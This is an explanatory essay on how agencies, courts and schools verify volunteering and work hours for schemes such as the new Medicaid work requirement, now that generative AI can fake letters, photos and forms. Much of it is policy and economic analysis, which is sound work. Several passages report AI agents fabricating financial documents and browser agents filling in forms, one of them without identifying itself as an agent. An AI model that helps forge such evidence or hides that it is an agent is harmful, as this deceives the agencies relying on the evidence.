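# Verifying human contribution when AI can fake effort and volunteering records

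## What must be proved when someone claims to have contributed?

Proof of effort is evidence that a particular person spent time or work on something. Courts ask for it when they sentence people to community service, and schools ask for it when they require volunteering for graduation. Benefit agencies ask for it before they release money, and universities before they award a credential. The evidence is mostly simple, such as a signed letter, a timesheet, an essay or a few photographs. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video from a written request, can now make much of this evidence without anyone having done the work.

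Suppose a woman tells an agency that she volunteered for 80 hours last month, the monthly total in the US work rules for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and hands in a letter from a food bank confirming it. The letter would have to establish that she exists and is one distinct person, that she was there, that she did the work, that it took 80 hours, and that it was worth something. One sentence on headed paper appears to cover all five claims, and the agency may never notice that it has accepted them all at once.

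### Five claims in one letter

Claimants must first prove that they are real, distinct people, because an agency that meets people only through a website cannot easily tell whether two accounts belong to two people. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many by running many accounts. Proof of personhood, a family of methods for showing that an account belongs to one real, distinct person, addresses only this problem. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that would certify that the holder is a person and reveal nothing else, so they could not show what the holder had done.

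Even if the agency has checked the woman's passport, it hasn't shown that she was at the food bank. A parent, a friend or someone she pays could have gone in her place. Jayne Cravens, a specialist in managing volunteers, acknowledges this problem in *Schools & Courts* (2020), a post on her own site, Coyote Communications, and adds that it happens in person as well as online.

Presence does not prove work, either. Cravens describes people who turn up to a beach clean-up for court-ordered service, sign in, sit in their cars listening to music, and come back at the end to have their hours signed off. The attendance sheet would be accurate, though they had done no work. Written work raises a similar problem, because the existence of a text does not prove who or what produced it. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that in 2026 a New Zealand judge sentencing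 a woman for arson typed a one-line request for a letter of remorse into two AI tools. The results persuaded him that her apology letters were also AI-generated.

A record can show that the right person did real, useful work without showing how long it took. The Library of Virginia lets volunteers correct the text of its online collection Virginia Chronicle, and it can see that they have done so. But its account system does not track time, so the library counts text correction towards volunteer hours only when staff supervise it in organised sessions.

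A contribution can also have value without anyone serving time. Tarrant County's *Community Service Restitution (CSR)* explains that judges in the Texas county may let people on probation give money to a food bank instead of working, at the legal minimum wage for each hour unless the court sets another rate. The food bank benefits, but nobody has served an hour. Some officials regard this as a legitimate form of service, but it is contested. *GBI probing Gwinnett solicitor's program involving charity donations* (Williams, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Georgia's state investigators were examining a programme that let people resolve their cases by giving to charity, while at least two other prosecutors' offices in the state ran similar ones. The opposite failure is an hour that benefits nobody. Cravens has complained for years about companies that sell service letters to people who have,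 at most, watched some videos.

### Who can cheat whom

The letter involves three parties. The claimant is the person who says they made the contribution. The attester is the person, organisation or device that confirms it, here the food bank. The relying party is the agency, school or employer that acts on the confirmation. Some schemes accept the claimant's own statement instead, which is called self-attestation. Where there is an attester, the relying party usually sees only a letter, and if it accepts the letter, it trusts both that the attester wrote it and that the attester told the truth.

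A claimant acting alone fakes who wrote the letter. In February 2016 five people in Rockland County, New York, faced felony charges over letters they had allegedly given to a town court, according to Mid Hudson News' *Five arrested in Rockland for faking community service letters of completion* (2016). Investigators found that one supposed signatory did not work for the school department named in the letter and that another did not work for the restaurant, according to Hudson Valley Country's *Five Arrested For Faking Community Service Letters of Completion*. A church had never issued the letter that bore its name. Contacting the organisation exposes this kind of fake. Such forgeries long predate AI, but AI has begun to appear in them. In 2026 a Tasmanian court jailed a man who had avoided a hearing with a false medical certificate, possibly made with AI's help, according to Pulse Tasmania's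 *AI suspected in forged hospital note used to dodge Hobart court appearance*.

If the person who signs a letter confirming volunteer hours is complicit, the letter is genuine but its contents are false. Connecticut prosecutors charged the executive director of a community kitchen in 2023 with selling two such letters for $1,000 each, according to the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *Torrington Woman Charged With Fabricating Physical Evidence and Forgery* (2023). The buyers had allegedly worked none of the hours. Calling the charity would have been useless, since the person with authority to confirm the hours was the one accused of selling them. Phone checks failed in this way in a Kansas City case, where the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the operator of a nonprofit sold false employment papers to people under court supervision. When federal probation officers called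 the number on file, he told them that the people they supervised worked for him. He later pleaded guilty, according to the IRS's *KC man pleads guilty to falsely claiming to hire ex-cons*.

A fact held by someone outside the bargain can expose a complicit attester. Cravens's *The Tangled Web of Making Donations to Complete Court-Ordered Community Service* summarises an affidavit from Wichita County, Texas, where police arrested the head of a nonprofit in July 2026 on charges that she had sold probationers their hours at $12 each. Several of her records placed people at Meals on Wheels, a charity that delivers food, but its local branches told a sheriff's deputy that they did not accept probationers. One entry credited five hours on a Saturday, when the charity was closed. Even so, the inquiry began only because a probationer had told her probation officer, and the deputy went through a list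 of completions that ran from January 2020 to July 2025.

Organised rings sell false letters. One operation sold e-books about caffeine addiction followed by a test, and reportedly issued its certificate of completed service even to people who got the answers wrong. A PayPal account linked to its websites held about $200,000, according to ABA Journal's *E-book author and her group charged in community-service scam*. Other sellers have targeted the relying party's own list of trusted attesters. Coyote Communications' *Consequences for faking community service* (2019) includes, among other cases, an Illinois florist who set up a charity to sell letters and registered it with the probation department as a place to do community service. A ring can therefore create its own attester instead of corrupting an existing one. The line between a ring and a single crooked charity is blurry, and they differ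 mostly in volume.

### When faking pays

A simple inequality describes the temptation. Faking pays when

*cost of fabrication + (chance of being caught × penalty) < cost of doing the work.*

To deter a claimant from faking, the chance of being caught must be at least the cost of doing the work minus the cost of faking it, divided by the penalty. For example, suppose the woman's time is worth $10 an hour, so 80 hours of work cost her $800, and the penalty is $2,000.

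| How she gets the letter | Cost to her | Penalty | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges it herself | $50 | $2,000 | 37.5% |
| Has AI produce it | $1 | $2,000 | about 40% |
| Buys it from a real charity at $8 an hour | $640 | $2,000 | 8% |
| Forges it herself, light penalty | $50 | $250 | no chance is high enough |

Fifty dollars is a realistic price, since the Kansas City operator admitted selling false pay stubs for that amount in 2019. Cutting it to a dollar moves the deterrent threshold by only about two and a half percentage points. Forging one letter was already cheap, and anyone willing to do it before AI had most of the incentive they have now.

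The price of a corrupt attester matters much more. If $1,000 bought 125 hours, the Connecticut letters cost $8 an hour, and at that price a small risk of exposure is enough to deter a buyer. At the $12 an hour alleged in Texas, 80 hours would cost $960, so buying them makes sense only for people who would lose more than $12 an hour by doing the work, as many would. For a claimant who would lose $25 an hour in wages or childcare, working the 80 hours would cost $2,000, and if a fake cost one dollar, only near-certain detection would deter her.

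Actual penalties vary too widely for one figure to represent them. Coyote Communications lists a man who was fined $250 over a false form in a New York town court, and another in Texas who spent 180 days in jail. A $250 fine is less than the $750 she saves, so she would still gain financially even if the court caught her every time. A criminal record is a further penalty, and a court can also order the hours done again, as one in Georgia did after a father forged a signature on his son's form. If every caught claimant had to pay the $2,000 and then do the 80 hours, the threshold for the $50 forgery would fall from 37.5% to about 27%. The inequality also leaves out conscience, which probably decides the matter for many claimants before they calculate anything.

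The effort needed to fake evidence does matter for one kind of evidence, laborious paperwork. In 2020 Cravens suggested that courts could check online volunteers through a running log, time-stamped photographs and screenshots of each finished piece. She judged, without measuring it, that faking all this would take about as many hours as the real work. If she was right, nobody had a reason to fake it, however lax the checking. More recently, in Coyote Communications' *What are the consequences of allowing court-ordered volunteers to make a donation*, she observed that AI could generate in seconds the written "self-reflections" that some online schemes accept. Paperwork that was once too laborious to be worth faking now needs checking almost as much as a plain letter does.

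### What AI can fabricate, and what that does to the odds

Adler and colleagues name two trends behind AI-assisted deception: AI output is getting harder to tell from a person's, and it is getting cheaper to produce in bulk. Both trends make deceivers less likely to be caught.

Documents give the clearest example of the first. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, took 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms and had AI coding agents replace the holder's identity with those of three invented applicants. The agents edited the text inside the original files, leaving the fonts, layout and sums of money unchanged. Three people with experience of reviewing loans then judged the results without being told that anything was wrong. In 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%), they gave a reason that pointed to the actual forgery. All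 14 reasons relied on mismatched numbers that the researchers had knowingly left in, such as an account number that changed between two parts of one statement. The reviewers identified no forgeries in the 31 files without such mismatches. This was a small exploratory study, with three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, by a company that works on detecting fakes. Still, a volunteering letter contains far fewer numbers than a bank statement, so it gives a reviewer fewer chances to find a mismatch.

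Identity documents may be harder to fake than a food bank's letter about a volunteer, which lacks their structural and forensic detail. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) found that publicly available image models could copy the surface look of an identity document but not the structural and forensic detail that specialists examine.

Photographs are less reliable. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 lay people real photographs and AI-made counterparts typical of everyday disputes, including receipts, damaged cars and delivered parcels. They were right 64.8% of the time, but did no better than chance against the two strongest image generators. They also rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs, which in a benefits office would mean refusing people who had told the truth. Four general-purpose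 AI models given the same task never rejected a real photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator. Newer generators have appeared since, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, point out that current ones can keep the same person recognisable from one picture to the next. A month of snapshots from the food bank could therefore seem to corroborate each other even though they all came from one set of reference images. They also describe a fraud against an Italian wealth manager that used cloned voices of its executives, which is relevant to any relying party that checks letters by telephone.

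AI agents could help people fake records in bulk. An agent is a program, built on a generative model, that carries out a task over many steps. A browser agent opens web pages, reads them and fills in forms. In February 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial browser agents on an online survey, with ten attempts each. Perplexity's agent finished all ten, Anthropic's Claude five and Google's Gemini none, and some agents refused on ethical grounds. A monthly report of volunteer hours is a similar form. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Perplexity's browser, Comet, keeps working on its own once a user has started it, without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent requires for sensitive actions. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent, so an organization relying on a form cannot count on being told that an agent filled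 it in.

The more letters an office receives, the smaller the share its staff can check. Suppose an office receives 100 letters a month and has time to follow up 50 of them, chosen at random, with a method that exposes four out of five fakes. A forger's chance of being caught is 40%, just enough to deter the woman with the one-dollar letter. If the office received 400 letters with the same staff, the chance would drop to 10%. The penalty would then have to rise from $2,000 to about $8,000 to have the same effect, and higher still if fakes had also become harder to expose.

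## Why do schemes demand effort, and what is lost when it can be faked?

An office that receives more letters than its staff can check could stop asking for them. Whether anyone would lose by that depends on why it asked for effort. There are four usual reasons. Effort can deter people who do not need the benefit. It can signal ability or commitment, as a carefully written application does. It can produce something useful, such as sorted food at a food bank, and it can make a payment look deserved to the taxpayers who fund it. Economists have developed the arguments about signalling and screening most fully, and they have measured some of the damage that AI has done in job applications.

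### Effort as a signal of ability

Employers cannot see before hiring how productive an applicant will be, but they can see what the applicant has chosen to do, such as finish a degree. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree separates good applicants from others only if getting it is less of a burden for the good ones, counting money, time and unpleasantness. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

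Suppose a training fund hopes to find able people by offering a grant worth 40 to anyone who submits a detailed written plan. The time and trouble of writing the plan is equivalent to losing 20 for able people and 60 for others.

| Situation | Cost to able people | Cost to others | Able people's gain | Others' gain | Who submits a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 60 | 20 | −20 | Able people only |
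| AI halves everyone's cost | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | Everyone |
| AI cuts the cost to 5 for everyone | 5 | 5 | 35 | 35 | Everyone |

If AI only halved the cost, the fund could restore it to 20 and 60 by asking for a plan twice as long. When the cost is 5 for everyone, a longer plan doesn't help. One eight times as long might cost 40, but it would cost able people as much as everyone else, so no length would attract them while putting off the rest.

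Applicants may keep writing plans even if the plans convey no information, because once everyone submits one, a person who doesn't looks like the worst sort of applicant. Spence showed that a requirement can survive this way.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied whether large language models, the AI systems that write text, had done this to job applications. They used internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their sample covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin explained in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on the site get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them.

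The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the particular job. They marked down proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier application. On a small subset, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two readers' scores differed from each other. The researchers estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job and submitting the proposal.

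On one job site, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. By then the site had its own AI writing tool, whose proposals scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. The tool's proposals that took longer scored lower.

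In the later period, hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were still more likely to earn five stars, but a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted this. Employers could no longer judge effort from proposals, even though it was still useful to know.

To estimate the effect of this, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before language models and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to win jobs once employers chose mainly on price. Details such as a worker's country and past ratings explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

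These simulated figures are for an extreme case, because in reality employers still paid something for a tailored proposal. The model also held everything else as it was before, including the kinds of work that employers wanted. And the researchers could see when someone used the site's own tool but not when someone pasted in text from ChatGPT, so they probably counted some proposals written with AI as written without it.

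*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, revised November 2026) examines the same website more closely around the launch of its writing tool in April 2023. It covers 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs over eight months. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare people with and without access. Access made letters more tailored, especially for workers who had tailored them least before. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers gave more weight to the site's reputation score, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%.

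Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. That is hard to reconcile with the simulated fall in wages, though they regard the result as preliminary and their data end five months after the launch. A shift towards reputation can also harm newcomers by favouring established workers, which totals do not show. Spence used the term "indices" for characteristics that a person cannot alter, and he included service records because nobody can change their own past. Employers on the site were moving from signals to indices, but a person who forges a service record in effect alters an index.

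Evidence from outside the site is broadly similar. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. The journal version reports that, in the paper's experiments, access caused a loss of information equivalent to a 4% to 9% rise in screening errors. Evaluators also wanted 6% to 9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background investigations. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved the cover letters of weaker applicants in particular but won them no more interviews, because the improvements were in standardised passages that mattered little to recruiters.

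### Effort as a test of need

A benefits agency usually wants to identify need rather than ability. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that an agency that cannot observe need directly may do better by making its benefit unpleasant to claim. They used the word "ordeal" for a burden whose only purpose is to put people off claiming. In their introduction to a symposium on the ethics of ordeals, Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from healthcare.

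In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. If claiming costs 11, the first person claims and gains 89 overall, while the second does not claim. The cost can be the same for everyone, unlike in Spence's model, because the two people value the payment differently.

Suppose the ordeal is a long form, and AI cuts the burden of completing it from 11 to 1. The person in need is now 99 better off instead of 89, but the other person also claims and gains 9. If the agency has a fixed budget and must halve each payment, and half the payment is worth half as much, the person in need ends up only 49 better off. So the easier form helps people in need only if someone pays for the extra claimants.

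Nichols and Zeckhauser thought work requirements could act as limited ordeals. A menial job is a small burden for someone with few alternatives, but it takes up hours that an impostor could have spent earning undeclared income. A false timesheet removes this obstacle because the impostor keeps those hours.

Besley and Coate (1992) made the idea precise in *Workfare versus Welfare*. Workfare is a benefit that people receive only if they work or do an approved activity. In their model, a government wants everyone to reach a minimum income as cheaply as possible, but it cannot observe what people earn or could earn. They assumed that the required work produces nothing, so that only its effect on who claims could justify it.

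Suppose the minimum income is $400 a week and there are 100 possible claimants. Twenty-five of them are poor and work 30 hours at $8 an hour, so they earn $240 and need another $160. The other 75 earn $24 an hour. If the agency pays $160 to anyone who asks, all 100 will ask. If it demands ten hours of work in return, the poor claimants have to give up ten hours of their paid jobs, so they need $240 from the agency to reach $400. Someone who earns $24 an hour would lose $240 in wages by giving up ten hours, so they have nothing to gain by claiming.

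| Scheme | Who claims | Weekly payment to each | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work requirement | All 100 | $160 | $16,000 |
| Ten hours of work, honestly done | 25 poor people | $240 | $6,000 |
| Ten hours of work, which anyone can fake for nothing | All 100 | $240 | $24,000 |

In the model, workfare is cheaper than aid with no work requirement when the poor person's wage is less than the better-off person's wage multiplied by the share of the group who are not poor. Here the poor person's wage is $8 and three-quarters of $24 is $18, so the condition is easily met. If 75 of the 100 were poor, the second figure would be $6, and the agency would save money by not requiring work. If people can fake the work, workfare becomes the most expensive of the three schemes, because the agency still pays the extra $80 to replace wages that recipients no longer lose.

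The case for workfare is weaker where the government can see earnings. A person on $24 an hour would then have to cut their earnings to $240 a week to pass for poor, and fewer people would do so, even without a work requirement. Reliable wage records could therefore partly replace timesheets. Besley and Coate also discuss a deterrent argument, in which unpleasant relief gives people a reason to avoid poverty, for example by finishing school. To deter people, the work requirement must exceed the hours a poor person would have worked anyway, which is 30 a week in the example. England's Poor Law of 1834, which placed the poor in workhouses, rested on this reasoning.

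Their model assumes that poor people are able to work, though they acknowledge that some are not. Officials can easily identify some of these people, but bad backs and certain mental illnesses are much harder to verify. The model also assumes that poverty comes from low earning power. If some people are poor because they find work especially hard to bear, a work requirement drives away the people it was meant to identify.

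Far smaller ordeals may be enough. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in Indonesia on PKH, a conditional transfer that paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. Families were formally required to send their children to school and attend health checks, but officials rarely enforced these conditions. Officials decided who qualified using a test of about 30 easily observed items, such as a house's roofing or a motorbike.

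The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one, officials followed the usual procedure of listing likely households, visiting them and enrolling those that passed an asset test. In the other, people who wanted the benefit had to travel a few kilometres to a registration site and queue, which took about half a day. Both groups used the same test.

In a 2013 draft of the study, Alatas and colleagues report that recipients' average consumption per person was 21% lower in villages where people had to apply for the benefit, and that the very poorest households there were twice as likely to receive it. Even so, only about 60% of the poorest applied, so requiring applications still missed many of the people the benefit was for. It did better only because the usual lists missed even more of them.

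In some villages the researchers placed the registration site further away. Fewer people applied, but the drop was about as large among the poor as among the better-off, so the longer trip did not improve targeting. The researchers think better-off people expected to fail the asset test and so didn't find the trip worthwhile. A small burden was enough to deter them because applicants also had to pass that test.

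A trip to a registration site is hard to fake, but many agencies take applications online, where a browser agent like those described earlier could fill in the form. The Indonesian data suggest what an agency would lose if applying took no effort. Alatas and colleagues estimated who would have received the benefit if officials had tested every household, and those recipients would have been less poor on average than the ones who had made the trip. People know things about their own poverty that an asset test misses, and their decisions about whether to make the trip revealed some of this information.

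### Paying for useful contributions

Besley and Coate assumed the work was useless to simplify their argument, but many schemes are meant to produce useful work. In *The Case for a Participation Income*, the British economist Anthony Atkinson (1996) proposed an income for all citizens, paid alongside social insurance rather than replacing it, on condition that they took part in society. Paid work, unpaid care, volunteering and education would all count, according to *Political Quarterly special issue on Tony Atkinson’s Participation Income*, published by BIEN, a network that promotes basic income. People who were disabled or unable to work would also qualify.

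Requiring recipients to contribute may direct effort to where people need it. Pérez‐Muñoz argues in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities* that these recipients would do more to meet unmet social needs than people who received an unconditional income and volunteered as they pleased. Supporters also present the requirement as a political compromise because it answers the complaint that an unconditional income is money for nothing.

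The standard objection is that officials could not verify most of these contributions at a reasonable cost. If a man says he spends 25 hours a week caring for his mother, there is no employer to ask, and the only witness is his mother, who may depend on his income. It is also unclear which hours count, since he might have cooked dinner for both of them anyway. Officials could accept his word, but then the scheme would pay almost anyone willing to sign a form, and would differ from an unconditional income mainly by excluding people who refuse to make a false claim. They could send inspectors into the home, which would be expensive and intrusive. Or they could accept only activities that produce records, such as paid work and enrolled courses, and leave out much of the unpaid care that made the proposal attractive.

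The political theorist Robert Goodin wrote that everything depends on what counts as socially useful and who decides whether a person has done enough. He thought such a scheme could be as oppressive as a tyrannical labour exchange at worst, and at best could pay people for good things they would be doing anyway.

A care diary was never strong evidence, because nobody could compare it with what had happened in the house, so AI's ability to produce a convincing one in seconds matters less to this objection than it may seem. Volunteering records are more vulnerable to AI, since officials might reasonably have relied on letters and photographs from a charity. The harm done by faking also depends on the scheme's aim. If a claimant invents ten hours at a food bank, the food bank goes without ten hours of help, but if the scheme's main purpose was to give the claimant a secure income, it has still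 achieved that. Public support may be more fragile. Voters who accepted the payment because recipients had earned it could turn against it after a few well-publicised frauds, even if nearly everyone was honest.

### Requirements that were waste anyway

There is a serious case for letting some of these requirements go. Spence himself gave an example in which signalling leaves everybody worse off. Half the workers are worth 1 to an employer and half are worth 2, so without any signal the employer pays everyone 1.5. Schooling costs the more productive workers half as much as it costs the others. To keep the less productive workers from copying them, the required schooling must cost those workers more than 1, which means it costs the productive ones more than 0.5. The productive workers are then paid 2 but keep less than 1.5 after the cost of schooling, and the others are paid 1. The schooling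 teaches nobody anything, and raising the requirement doesn't improve the sorting. If AI made the schooling easy to fake and employers stopped asking for it, every worker would gain.

Spence accepted that putting the right people in the right jobs has value in itself, and that signalling has to be compared with realistic alternatives. Freelancer.com offers such a comparison. Before ChatGPT, an average job there drew 29 applications, which took about a minute and a half each to write, or some 43 minutes altogether. The signal took little effort to produce, so AI has saved very little time by reducing that effort. The simulated loss from removing the signal was also small overall, at about 1% of the total gain to workers and employers. Workers bore the loss, while employers came out slightly ahead.

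A college essay or a month of compulsory service takes far more effort, so more could be saved, but only if the institution drops the requirement. If applicants keep submitting essays that nobody believes, they still spend some effort on them. If the institution instead asks for evidence that takes more effort to produce, as the evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments did, honest applicants may end up doing more work than before.

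Some requirements are worth keeping even when many people cheat. In the workfare example, the agency spends $16,000 a week if it demands no work. With a ten-hour requirement, it spends $6,000 on the 25 poor claimants and another $240 on each better-off person who fakes the hours. The requirement therefore saves money as long as no more than 41 of the 75 better-off people cheat. These figures cover only the agency's payments to claimants, not the cost of checking timesheets or the ten hours that each honest claimant spends on useless work.

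## How do benefit schemes check hours of work and service?

Most US states are now preparing to check hours of work and service for a large part of their population. A July 2025 law, often called H.R. 1, requires many adults to work, study, train or volunteer to get or keep Medicaid, and states must apply the requirement from 1 January 2027. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, issued the detailed rules in June 2026 in *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026).

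On 13 November CMS said that until the end of June 2027 states may check compliance without denying or ending anyone's coverage for failing to comply. States have until 11 December to decide whether to enforce the requirement from January instead, as Galewitz (2026) reports in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*.

### Who has to show hours

The requirement applies to people aged 19 to 64 who are not pregnant, are not on Medicare (the federal insurance mainly for older people) and qualify for Medicaid through its expansion to low-income adults. The income limit is about $22,000 a year for a single person. Roughly 20 million people were in this group in 2025. Forty states and the District of Columbia have expanded Medicaid, and a few others, including Georgia and Wisconsin, run similar schemes that the requirement also covers.

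Many people in the group are exempt. CMS's summary of the rule, *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), lists exemptions for parents and carers of a child aged 13 or under or of a disabled person, Native Americans, veterans with a total disability rating, people in drug or alcohol treatment and people who are "medically frail". Anyone else can meet the requirement for a month with 80 hours of work, community service or an approved work programme, or a mix of these. Enrolling at least half-time in education also counts, as does earning $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

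Medicaid's requirement of 80 hours a month will be lighter in most places than it sounds. Applicants must show one to three months of activity immediately before they apply, depending on the state. People already enrolled must show at least one month between renewals, which will usually come every six months, and the state cannot choose which month. Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, surveyed the 43 Medicaid agencies they expected to be affected and found that 34 planned to require only one month at renewal. Under that policy, 160 hours a year are enough, or about three hours a week on average. Indiana and New Hampshire planned to check every quarter and require activity in every month, which comes to 960 hours a year.

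The difference changes the incentive to cheat. The woman with the food bank letter would save $800 by faking one month, and a 40% chance of a $2,000 penalty would deter her. If Indiana asked her for a whole quarter at once, she would save $2,400 by faking it, and a $2,000 penalty would not deter her even if the state caught her every time.

### What the state looks up first

H.R. 1 requires states to use the data they already have, or can reasonably obtain, before they ask anyone for paperwork. The process runs as follows:

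1. The state looks for a reason to exempt the person. It searches the application, its own files, the last 12 months of medical claims, and records from other bodies, such as prisons and the offices that run food assistance.
2. If it finds no exemption, it looks for a qualifying activity in wage, payroll, enrolment and benefit records. It must try every route, so if someone qualified through a job last time and the job has disappeared from the data, the state must also look for study, training, service and sufficient income.
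3. If the records are not enough, the state writes to the person, who has 30 days to show that they complied or are exempt. They can reply online, by phone, by post or in person.
4. If the person does not show this in time, the state refuses or ends coverage. The person can appeal, and can apply again whenever they like.

States may collect all their data at once instead of following this order, but they cannot go straight to the letter. Officials in focus groups told Tolbert and colleagues that data matching might settle between 60% and 80% of cases among people already enrolled. Nebraska, which began enforcing the requirement in May 2026, put its own figure at 74%, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. New applicants are harder to check. A state has no medical claims to show that someone who has never been on Medicaid is ill, and wage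 data arrive too late to show what they earned last month.

More data would help, but states have to build the connections to it. In the survey, 29 agencies cited lack of time as an obstacle and 27 cited running costs.

### Which activities leave a trail

A job with an employer is the easiest activity to confirm, because the employer already reports wages for tax and other purposes. The state may not learn how many hours the person worked, though, since many financial records show only pay. CMS therefore accepts income in place of hours. Someone who earns $20 an hour reaches the $580 threshold after 29 hours and meets the 80-hour requirement without accounting for the other 51. For people who earn less than $580, a state may divide their income by $7.25 and credit them with that many hours. In CMS's example, a person who earns $380 a month gets credit for 52 hours and needs 28 more from other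 activities.

States check education in a similar way. The school decides whether a student is enrolled at least half-time, and the state can often confirm this through the National Student Clearinghouse, a national database of enrolments. For students below half-time, CMS counts each credit as one hour of class and two hours of homework a week. A three-credit course therefore counts as about 39 hours a month, of which 26 are homework that nobody checks. The state confirms that the person has enrolled but does not check whether they study. However, CMS does not count independent or self-paced online preparation for a high-school equivalency certificate unless it is part of a state-approved programme, and approved online programmes must be able to monitor hours.

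| Activity | Records a state may be able to look up | What the claimant may have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Job with an employer | Quarterly wage data, payroll databases, food assistance files | Pay stubs |
| Gig work or self-employment | Platform or bank account data, if the person consents | Their own records of income |
| Half-time study | Enrolment databases, with gaps for community colleges and high-school equivalency courses | Transcript or class schedule |
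| Approved work programme | Files of the agency that runs or supervises it | Confirmation from the programme |
| Community service | Usually none, though some states can use a cash assistance system that logs service hours | Letter or log from the organisation |
| Cash, unpaid or in-kind work | Usually none | Whatever the state accepts |
| Caring for someone at home | Usually none | Often only their own statement |

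In the lower rows, the claimant has to supply the evidence, which AI can generate. The upper rows are also vulnerable when a job is too new to appear in the wage data, because the state then has to rely on a pay stub. The loan reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study spotted few of the AI-edited financial documents they saw. The state does eventually receive the missing wage data, which a lender may not, and an official who compared them with the stub at the next renewal would discover the invented job. The state cannot make this check on volunteering, which never appears in wage data.

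The test is therefore easier for people whose activity is already recorded. A worker earning $20 an hour qualifies with 29 hours, which a computer finds, while a volunteer needs 80 hours and has to document them.

### Confirming community service

CMS defines community service as unpaid work in a structured programme, under a public or nonprofit organisation, for the direct benefit of the community. Serving at a food bank, tutoring or cleaning a park can count, but helping a friend move house or campaigning for a political party does not. The organisation must oversee the activity and record its type, the dates and hours, and a contact who can confirm them. A comparable federal definition for cash assistance requires supervision, but CMS omitted this because it reasoned that a structured programme already ensures enough oversight.

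CMS recommends that states exchange data directly with the organisations where they can. Officials told Tolbert and colleagues that they probably could not get data on most volunteering, and some were drafting forms for people to use instead. CMS suggests that a satisfactory record might include a description of the programme and the activity, the dates and hours, the organisation's name and address, and the name and contact details of someone who can confirm the record. States must also keep enough on file to justify their decision to an auditor.

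Because a language model can fill in every line of such a record, the record is useful mainly if somebody calls the food bank and reaches a real person who remembers the volunteer. A complete file would satisfy an auditor even if the letter in it were false. If the person who vouched for the hours is complicit, as with the letters allegedly sold in Connecticut, a call cannot expose the fraud.

CMS does not let states restrict service to organisations with the federal tax status that most large charities hold, because that would shut out local government agencies, religious groups and small social service providers. This is fair to honest volunteers, but it means officials cannot reject a letter just because the sender is missing from the federal list of charities. CMS also lets court-ordered service count, so a letter bought to satisfy a probation officer could also secure health insurance,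 which makes it worth more to the buyer.

### When a claimant's word is enough

In May 2026, before the rule appeared, the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) predicted that CMS would allow self-attestation for a while and then insist on verification. The rule is close to that but less absolute. Until 31 December 2027, a state that finds nothing in its data may accept information without documents, even when the person could easily have obtained one. From 1 January 2028, it must generally require a document if one is "reasonably available", and CMS expects that volunteers can usually get one from the organisation they served.

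Self-attestation does not end in 2028, because the state must still accept other information if no document is reasonably available. The state decides what information is sufficient. CMS gives the examples of someone who looks after disabled parents at home and is unlikely to have any paperwork, and people who have lost their papers in a fire or flood. Medical frailty and some exemptions follow separate rules.

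The Georgetown centre, which opposes the requirement, argued that H.R. 1 already lets states accept people's word about exemptions indefinitely, because they may "elect to not require" verification. In a survey it cited, 29 of 43 states planned to use self-declaration and only five had ruled it out. The argument applies to exemptions such as mental illness, not to the 80 hours, so whether or not it is correct, a volunteer will need a letter in 2028 unless she can show that she could not reasonably get one.

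### What has happened in Nebraska

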